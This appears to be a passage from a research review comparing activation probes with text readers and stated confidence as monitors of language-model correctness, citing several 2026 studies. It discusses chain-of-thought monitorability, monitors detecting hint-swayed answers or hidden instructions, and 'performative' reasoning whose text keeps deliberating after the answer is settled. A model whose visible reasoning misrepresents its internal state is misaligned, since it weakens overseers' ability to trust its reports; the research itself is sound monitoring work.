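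An overseer who checks finished answers can accept the first of these problems, because a score is equally useful to them whether it comes from foresight or from checking. The problem still affects the comparison with text, because a reader can also check a conclusion stated in the text.

### Reading the first 48 tokens

Kirin then repeated the test on 599 new questions, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Forty-eight tokens was the longest cut-off at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. Kirin fixed this rule and the analysis before generating any data. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, which is based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

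Token confidence is a weak baseline, so Kirin also trained three text-based models on the question and the same 48 tokens: a TF-IDF classifier, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT. A second set of 1,164 harder questions provided 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which allowed a better within-question test.

| Readout | First set, across questions | Second set, across questions | Second set, within questions |
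|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | not reported |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | not reported | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Probe | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |

DeBERTa did about as well as the probe in every column. The probe's 0.243 lead over token confidence is therefore little evidence that the signal is missing from the text.

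Much of the signal across questions probably reflects how difficult the questions are. On the second set, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the probe's. One of those facts was the correct option, which an overseer would not know.

The within-question result cannot come from difficulty. The probe seems instead to detect when the model is rushing towards an answer. In most pairs, the model committed to a conclusion earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. Across the 237 pairs in the second set, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others. Word counts can pick up the rushing too, since TF-IDF did as well as the probe.

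The evidence that probe and text perform equally well is also limited. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa at ranking answers to the same question when Kirin scored all the pairs, but not on the 57 pairs held out from training. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a sibling of the model, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

### What a reader has to learn from

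The number of mistakes in the training data also affects the comparison. In Kirin's first set, about 88% of the answers were right, so the readers had few wrong ones to learn from. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it gave instead of the last, 77 of 1,745 labels changed. DeBERTa's AUROC dropped from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. The 48 tokens were the same, so such a large drop suggests that DeBERTa's training was unstable. Kirin trained each reader only once for each set of labels, and the relabelled test contained only 29 wrong answers.

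A probe probably works better with few labels because it starts from numbers the model computed while working on the problem. A model that reads the text has to learn which parts matter, or already be able to judge the answer. Needing fewer labels is a practical advantage for probes, but it doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

BERT's results with 10,000 training answers show that more labels don't make up for a model that reads text poorly. A larger model isn't always better either, since Qwen did worse than the smaller DeBERTa in every column of the table. The most informative experiment would be to fine-tune a capable language model on a dataset like Subhnil and colleagues' 144,000 traces and compare it with a probe on the same test problems.

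### Choosing which answers to accept

Kirin also tested the probe in practical use. In one test, a system accepted the 70% of answers with the highest scores and declined to give the rest. When the scores used surface features alone, 88.4% of the accepted answers were right. Adding the probe that read up to the final-answer line raised this to 92.6%. This gain doesn't depend on whether the reasoning had already stated the conclusion, but Kirin did not compare the probe with a fine-tuned reader in this test.

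The gain disappeared when Kirin tested the 48-token probe against a baseline that had four finished answers to each question. The baseline's inputs were the number of answers that agreed, their length and token probabilities, and facts about the question. Adding the probe changed the average error rate among accepted answers by less than 0.001. The early probe is therefore mainly useful for decisions that must be made before the answers are finished.

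In another test, the system had to return one of four finished answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, a probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with an expected 23 for random choice. A selector that used only features such as length and whether there was a final-answer line picked a right one 35 times, mostly by avoiding answers with no readable conclusion. On 32 other questions where every answer had a readable conclusion, the probe was right 27 times and the selector 24, a difference too small to show which is better.

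### A target that the text may not show

In *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), the text readers did much worse than the probe, but they were predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details, not correctness. Each physics problem came in four versions that differed in one detail with no bearing on the answer. For example, one problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object, and only the floor area of the laboratory changes. The researchers called a problem sensitive if the model's log-probability for the correct answer was at least 0.5 lower in at least one other version than in the first, a drop of about 40% or more in probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, half of 140 problems were sensitive.

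These are the AUROCs for predicting sensitivity on 135 problems:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt, averaged over the four versions | 0.760 |
| Classifier trained on token entropy | 0.727 |
| Classifier trained on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier trained on the reasoning text | 0.599 |
| Language model prompted to judge | 0.480 |

The text readers had little information to use. In the floor-area example, the model gave the correct answer of 36.0 joules in all four versions, but the log-probability it assigned to that answer fell by 1.03 from the first version to the last. A drop like that can leave the output text unchanged. Correctness, by contrast, depends only on the question and the answer. The prompted judge also had no labels to learn from, and the reasoning classifier had only 135 problems.

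Token entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, reflects such changes directly. The probe's lead over token entropy was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. The lead may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 28 layers. Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with a trained uncertainty baseline on the same resampled problems, since comparisons with word counts or random directions make probes look better than they are.

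Token-level uncertainty is also a strong baseline for predicting correctness. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used changes in this uncertainty over a trace to predict whether the answer was correct, and reached an AUROC of 0.783 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. A method that analyses the same model's internal computation has a published AUROC of 0.702, although the two figures come from separate papers.

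## Do activations hold information that the text does not?

In principle, activations hold no information that the text does not, because anyone with the full text and the model's weights can recompute them. Most readers can't do that computation, so activations can still help them. The measured benefit is usually small when the reader already uses the other available signals.

### A limit on the possible advantage

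Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare two ideal monitors. One sees the prompt and the reasoning trace, and the other also sees the activations. Each makes the best prediction that its evidence allows, with unlimited computing power. The difference in their accuracy satisfies

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*_{T,L} - \text{Acc}^*_{T} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)}$$

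The symbols have these meanings:

- $X$ is the prompt, $Z_T$ is the reasoning text and $Z_L$ is the activations.
- $Y$ is what the monitors predict, in this case whether the answer is right.
- $\text{Acc}^*_T$ is the accuracy of the ideal monitor that sees $X$ and $Z_T$, and $\text{Acc}^*_{T,L}$ is the accuracy of the one that also sees $Z_L$.
- $I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)$ is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows the prompt and the text.

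The difference can't be negative because an ideal monitor can ignore the activations. It can be positive only if the activations change the monitor's probabilities, and the mutual information limits the average size of that change.

The upper limit is loose. Suppose the text leaves the ideal monitor 80% sure of every prediction, which is an entropy of 0.50 in natural-log units. If the activations remove a tenth of that entropy, the mutual information is 0.05 and the formula allows a gain in accuracy of up to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32 percentage points, although accuracy can rise by only 20 points. The formula is most informative when the mutual information is zero, because the two monitors must then be equally accurate.

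### Why an unlimited reader needs no activations

For an ordinary language model, the mutual information is zero. The hidden states are a fixed function $F$ of the tokens and the weights $\theta$:

$$Z_L = F_\theta(X, Z_T)$$

The model picks its tokens partly at random, but the picks are visible in the text. Once the text is known, the hidden states have no uncertainty left, so they can't reduce the uncertainty about anything else:

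$$I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T) \le H(Z_L \mid X, Z_T) = 0$$

A reader with unlimited computing power who knew the weights would therefore gain nothing from seeing the activations. Anwar and colleagues' result allows the activations to vary while the text stays the same, which does not happen in an ordinary language model. The reader would also gain nothing from seeing the token probabilities or the spread of repeated answers, since both could be computed from the text and weights.

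Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained some monitors on hidden states from a live run and others on states recomputed by replaying the saved tokens, and the two kinds performed almost identically.

The argument requires the complete text, so it doesn't apply when a customer sees only a summary of the reasoning or can't see the instructions a company put before the question. It also fails for a diffusion language model, because the finished text doesn't show the passes that produced it. Rounding differences between computers can make the same text produce slightly different activations, although this probably matters little for predicting correctness.

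### What a limited reader can compute

A 40-digit number determines its prime factors, but someone with only pencil and paper is unlikely to find them. Writing the factors next to the number adds no information in the strict sense, yet it helps that person a lot. Hidden states can help a reader of the model's text in the same way, by supplying the results of a computation that the reader couldn't do.

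Anwar and colleagues describe a measure of such *usable information* and apply it to reasoning text and outputs. Applied to activations, it becomes

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, f(X, Z_T))\bigr] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, f(X, Z_T, Z_L))\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of predictors the reader can use, and $\ell$ is the loss function, such as log loss. The formula compares the reader's lowest average loss with and without the activations. The result depends on $\mathcal{V}$, so the same activations can help a classifier that counts words but not a stronger reader.

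The strongest such reader is a copy of the model itself. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's error into an *information gap*, which comes from misjudging what the model will output, and an *elicitation error*, from misjudging the output itself. A monitor that uses the model's own weights to predict its output has no information gap, but it can still make elicitation errors, for example by judging a false claim to be true, as the model does.

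Privileged access therefore makes sense only relative to an observer who can't run the model. How much such an observer gains from hidden states depends on what other signals they have and how well they use them.

### How much hidden states add to other signals

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this incremental value for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its identifier in a standard catalogue. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but incorrect identifier counted as right. The other task was multiple choice and was scored in the usual way.

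Their baseline combined five blocks of output-side signals:

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Identifiers in the response | Chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, explicit confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement among samples |
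| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all options |

They trained a logistic regression on each block and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on a layer 70% of the way through the model, and measured how much the AUROC rose:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

$S^*$ is the combined baseline and $H$ is the probe. AUROC here measures how well each predictor separates wrong answers from right ones.

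| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

All five gains are distinguishable from zero. A gain of 0.039 means the combined predictor correctly orders about four more of every hundred right–wrong pairs. In open recall, the gain is 0.004, or four more pairs in a thousand.

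Used alone, the probes scored highest in open recall, but that was also where they added the least to the baseline. The baseline there was already so good that even a perfect predictor could have improved Qwen's AUROC by only 0.011. A classifier given only the identifiers scored 0.983 for Qwen, probably because the responses contained fewer than 900 different identifiers and it could memorise which were made up.

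A probe can also add little because it detects the same mistakes as the baseline. Suppose the baseline, which uses output-side signals, catches 90 of 100 wrong answers and a probe catches 80. If 78 of those 80 are among the baseline's 90, the probe adds only two. Li and colleagues found that improving the probe helped little, both because of this overlap and because the baseline left so little room for improvement. When they gave Qwen each identifier in a separate statement about whether it exists, the probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding it to the baseline rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

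Memorised identifiers would help less with new techniques. Li and colleagues also divided the identifiers into five groups and tested classifiers on each group after training them on the other four. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.004 to 0.029, the same gain as in multiple choice. They also labelled the answers differently in this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that 0.004 underestimates the gain for unfamiliar identifiers.

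A weak baseline can make the gain from hidden states look much larger. Without the token probabilities and repeated samples, the AUROC of Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568. Adding hidden states then raised it by 0.257 instead of 0.029, almost nine times as much, even though the final predictor was worse (0.825 instead of 0.849).

Even the multiple-choice gains don't show that the information was missing from the text. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so there was no reasoning to read. Llama typically wrote an explanation of almost 900 characters, and adding the full response to its baseline removed about a third of the gain. The baseline represented that text only by its words and short character sequences. A reader that could follow the explanation might remove more of the gain, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

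### Predicting one's own answers and another model's

If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own correctness better than another equally capable model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question was right. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to do this for their own answers and for each other's, given either the question alone or the question and the full response. A fine-tuned copy of a model can still compute much the same hidden states as the original, so it should be able to use most of the information in them.

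These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Qwen's answers, question only | Llama's answers, question only | Qwen's answers, with response | Llama's answers, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Given Llama's response, Qwen predicted whether it was correct much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. A model that knows the right answer needs little information about how another model reached its response.

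Given only the question, Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness, but the results in the table are also consistent with a small amount. Qwen's lead over Llama was 0.031 on Qwen's answers and 0.006 on Llama's, a difference of 0.025. We would expect such a difference if each model had a slight advantage on its own answers and Qwen was the better predictor overall. Two pairs of smaller models show the same pattern, with differences of 0.018 and 0.010. These differences are small enough to be noise, and the pattern reverses when the predictors are also given the response.

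Without fine-tuning, a model can even be worse at judging its own answers than other models' answers. Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge one another's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs between 0.819 and 0.844 on the other models' answers but only 0.794 on its own. One likely reason is that the same error that leads a model to give a false answer also leads it to judge that answer correct.

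Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. This *generalized correctness model* predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers. So an overseer with records from several models should probably use all of them.

This comparison is weaker evidence against privileged access because both predictors start from Qwen3-8B and so share any privileged access it has. The generalized model was also trained on eight models' answers, and so on about eight times as many examples. Its advantage shows that other models' records are useful, but the comparisons between Qwen and Llama test self-knowledge better.

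### How agreement between models can hide self-knowledge

Those comparisons have their own problem because different models tend to get the same questions right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this agreement can hide privileged access.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and researchers want to predict when A is right. They train one probe on A's hidden states and another on B's. The first probe can predict whether A will be right with 80% accuracy on every kind of question. B's hidden states contain perfect information about whether *B* will be right but nothing specific to A, so the second probe can do no better than predict that A will be right whenever B is.

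| Outcome | Questions | Correct predictions from A's states | Correct predictions from B's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Both models wrong | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Only A right | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Only B right | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

On the 200 questions where only one model is right, the probe on A's states predicts A's correctness 80% of the time, while the probe on B's states never does. Both probes are still 80% accurate overall because B's probe makes up the difference on questions where the models agree. Their equal overall accuracy therefore does not establish that A lacks privileged access to its own correctness.

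The difference on those 200 questions exaggerates A's advantage. A is right on them exactly when B is wrong, so a probe that relied on information about B's correctness would do worse than random guessing, which would get half of them right. Such a difference is therefore better as evidence that models have some information specific to themselves than as a measure of how much they have.

### Self-knowledge about facts but not mathematics

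Ashuach and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. For each model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the other models' hidden states, and compared how well they predicted whether that model would answer correctly.

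On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage in predicting its correctness. Gemma's states were the best predictor of Gemma's correctness on the factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness. Gemma therefore seems to represent questions in a way that is generally more useful for predicting correctness. Any two models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, much as in the example.

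Ashuach and colleagues then kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, every model's own states now did better than the best outside states, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was about 5%, but this is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

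The differences in AUROC were smaller. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the best outside ones. So Gemma's states contained something that the others lacked, but predictions from them were barely better than guessing on these questions. These figures are averages over layers, and at the best layer the advantage was 0.081.

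The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the measured layers. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' explanation that the model retrieves what it has learned about the people and things in the question. Another model's hidden states can't fully reflect what this model learned in training. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) scores showed a similar small effect.

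In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage over another model's, even on problems where the two models disagreed. On MATH, the differences were close to zero. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, the other model's states often did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that how hard a math problem is depends mainly on its structure, which any capable model can represent.

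This may explain part of Xiao and colleagues' result, because they scored their predictors on all the test questions, not only those where the models disagreed. But Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, so they can't detect a mistake in a particular attempt. A model might still have privileged access to a sign error it has just made, even in mathematics. Their experiment also compares hidden states only with other hidden states, so it doesn't show how much of the factual advantage a well-trained text reader could match.

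### Does the original computation matter?

Oldfield and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the computation. Their monitors predicted behaviour change instead of correctness. In one task, the user hinted at one of two answers, and a model then judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. Whenever the model gave the hinted answer, the monitor predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The model answered in a single token, with no reasoning trace.

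Each monitor was a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that became active only after the model had answered. It could read the hidden states from the whole exchange. Oldfield and colleagues compared a monitor that used the original hidden states with three others, which used states from the same model reading a changed version of the exchange:

- a paraphrase of the post
- the exact text of the exchange, put into a single user message
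- the exact exchange, with an added instruction explaining that it was a replay

They trained each monitor separately on its own version, but all of them predicted what had happened in the original exchange.

With the original states, the monitors had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 for four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The best changed version scored 0.004 to 0.014 lower. In a second task, where the model had a hidden instruction to accept a code change, the difference was about 0.01 for both models tested. On the first task, the AUROCs for the paraphrases were 0.07 to 0.10 below those for the original states, so the exact wording mattered far more than the exact computation.

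The original states were more useful on cases where paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint made a difference. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one with the original states had the highest average AUROC for every model, often by a larger margin than usual. The researchers used the paraphrases only to select these cases, so every monitor in this comparison read the post in its original wording.

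A simpler signal, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 over all cases in the first task. But its AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on the cases that changed under paraphrase than on the others. The original states must therefore contain more information than how strongly the model preferred its answer.

All of these monitors use activations, so the experiment doesn't compare activations with text. It shows that an overseer who has the weights and the exact text can recover nearly all the signal by having the model reread the exchange, even in a different format. This is expected from the determinism argument, although that argument guarantees identical hidden states only for identical input.

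Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, also studied behaviour change, but compared activations with text more directly. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read a conversation with another model and predict whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that describe the model's activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus.

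The tools' descriptions often included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely included a claim that one caused the other. For one tool, a search found such claims in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. A correctness probe has an advantage over these tools because it is trained on the outcome it has to predict. Karvonen and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about general descriptions of activations than about how much information the activations contain.

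## When and why do text and activations disagree?

A model's stated confidence can disagree with a probe's estimate from its activations. The two scores may be on different scales, the stated confidence may come from a partly separate computation, or the probe may predict something other than correctness.

| | Probe: likely right | Probe: likely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text sounds sure | Usually a right answer, but sometimes an error such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" | Qwen3-14B's answers to SimpleQA, with an average stated confidence of about 73% and an average probe score of at most 14% |
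| Text sounds unsure | DeepSeek-R1 going through the options of a history question three times, although a probe could predict its choice from the start | DeepSeek-R1 early in a graduate-level science question, when neither its text nor a probe shows which option it will choose |

The 14% limit follows from Qwen's 6.6% accuracy and the probe's ECE of 0.075 in Xi and colleagues' study. The two DeepSeek examples come from a probe that predicts which answer the model will give, so they show whether the model has settled on an answer, not whether that answer is right.

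### Disagreements of scale

Where the text and the probe fall in this table depends on the cut-offs for "sure" and "likely right", and some disagreements disappear when both scores are on the same scale. On 3,020 forecasts by Sarfati and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a stated confidence of 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A well-calibrated probe with no information beyond the stated confidence would give those answers about 0.44, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would disagree with the text about all of them.

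The probe in that study had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, but their AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 and 0.758). Rescaling the stated confidence would therefore probably remove much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it, because two readouts can have the same AUROC and still make different mistakes.

For two other models, which had no special training in forecasting, the probe also ranked answers better:

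| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Some traces revealed the answer or its probability before the probe stopped reading. Without those traces, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, but the smaller lead could be due to chance. So only GLM-4.5-Air clearly shows a disagreement that rescaling cannot fix.

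### Correct answers and eventual answers

A *correctness probe* and an *eventual-answer probe* can use the same hidden state $h$ but estimate different probabilities:

$$c(h) = \Pr(A = A^* \mid h), \qquad e_a(h) = \Pr(A = a \mid h)$$

Here $A$ is the answer the model will finally give, $A^*$ is the correct answer and $a$ is one of the options. Researchers need an answer key to train the correctness probe, but they need only the model's final answers to train the eventual-answer probe. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, $e_a$ should be close to 1 for that answer, while $c$ should be close to 0.

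A high $e_a$ therefore means that the model's choice is predictable, but the prediction can still be wrong. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about a line of Python code. An eventual-answer probe reached 90% confidence in option B. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the syntax differs from Python 2, and both its text and the probe moved to option C.

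Other probes predict the confidence a model will state, or whether it will approve its own answer when asked to check it. These probes can also predict the model's response accurately without detecting mistakes.

### Sure text, doubtful activations

A model's stated confidence may draw on a different internal estimate from the one a correctness probe reads, so the two can differ in more than scale. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found evidence of at least two partly separate confidence signals. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured confidence in two ways. The first, "calibrated confidence", was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. For the second, stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to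 pick one of ten levels. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. When the models were allowed to decline a question, each measure helped predict when they would decline, even after accounting for the other.

For Gemma 3 27B, they also trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. Stated and calibrated confidence were mostly different signals, since calibrated confidence alone accounted for about 12% of the variance in stated confidence and the hidden state added another 27%.

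The same hidden state predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. A model can therefore have rich internal signals of confidence that are weak predictors of whether it is right. Steering showed this too. When the researchers pushed the hidden states from low to high confidence, the share of questions Gemma declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

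The AUROC of 0.59 comes from one model, one position and a difficult set of questions, so it doesn't mean activations generally predict correctness this badly. Xi and colleagues' probe, which read the hidden state after the reasoning, reached 0.948 on TriviaQA.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the flow of information between tokens to trace the source of Gemma's stated confidence. Blocking information from the question and answer to the position that produces the rating changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking information to that position from the line break after the answer, where their steering experiments had located a stored estimate, changed it in about 21%. This supports the idea that the model retrieves the stored estimate instead of judging the answer again. Most ratings did not change, so the model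 probably uses other routes too.

The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable the words were. But if it relies on a summary stored at one position, a probe that reads other positions may use information missing from that summary.

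Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a good estimate of their accuracy and fail to use it when they state their confidence. They trained one probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often the model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states when asked for a rating without an answer. The probes had $R^2$ values of up to 0.55 and 0.85 on test questions. Miao and Ungar then compared the directions of the two probes' weights:

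$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which Miao and Ungar take as evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two of the numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together. A probe that uses only one of them and a probe that uses only the other have a cosine of 0 but give identical scores. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually nearly perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar instead defined each direction as the difference between the average hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring cases, the cosine rose to 0.26 in one layer, so the measured separation depends on how the directions are computed.

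When the prompt asked for an answer and a rating together, the cosine between these average directions fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the change must come from the prompt. This result therefore doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that a long reasoning trace improves stated confidence.

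Their steering results are stronger evidence that stated confidence can move separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the confidence direction raised the average rating on MATH from 45% to 86% or lowered it to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This shows that steering can bring the stated number closer to the probe's estimate, although better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better ranking.

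Training can have a similar effect. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B initially gave high confidence to right answers and many wrong ones. After calibration training, it gave low confidence to many of the wrong answers, and the paper concludes that training sharpened the connection between the hidden states and the stated confidence. This fits Miao and Ungar's account, but training changes the model, so it may also have created some of the distinction that the model then reported.

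Sometimes the text expresses no doubt because nobody has asked the model about it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B check its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For the wrong answers, a probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer predicted whether the model would approve it with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best predictor based on stated confidence and token probabilities. That hidden state cannot depend on the later request to check the answer, so much of the verdict was predictable before the request.

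However, this probe predicts the model's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Even a perfect version would fail to flag the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma approves. An overseer can also get the verdict by asking the model. The same hidden state contained some information about whether the model could fix a mistake. Among wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the output-side signals.

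A prompt's wording can also make text sound too sure. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with a measure based on token probabilities. A prompt's tone could raise stated confidence without making it follow the token probabilities more closely, and asking the model to reflect its internal probabilities was not enough by itself to make its stated confidence follow them. Detecting this disagreement requires token probabilities but not hidden states.

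### Unsure text, settled activations

There is less evidence that correctness probes detect confidence the text doesn't express. When Sarfati and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gave confidence ratings below 50%, its forecasts were right about as often as those ratings implied, so on average there was little unexpressed confidence to detect. The main evidence that activations can indicate confidence missing from the text comes from eventual-answer probes.

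Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

- An attention probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far and gave a probability for each option. Its training examples stopped at random points, so that it would work anywhere in a trace.
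- For a forced answer, the researchers cut off the trace and made the model choose immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the trace so far. It named the option the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text did not show one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the best attention probes predicted the final choice on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions. Probes that read a single token reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

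The researchers call reasoning *performative* when the text goes on deliberating although the final answer is already predictable. To measure it, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace:

$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

A value near zero means both improved at about the same rate. The researchers repeated the calculation with forced answers in place of the probe.

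| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

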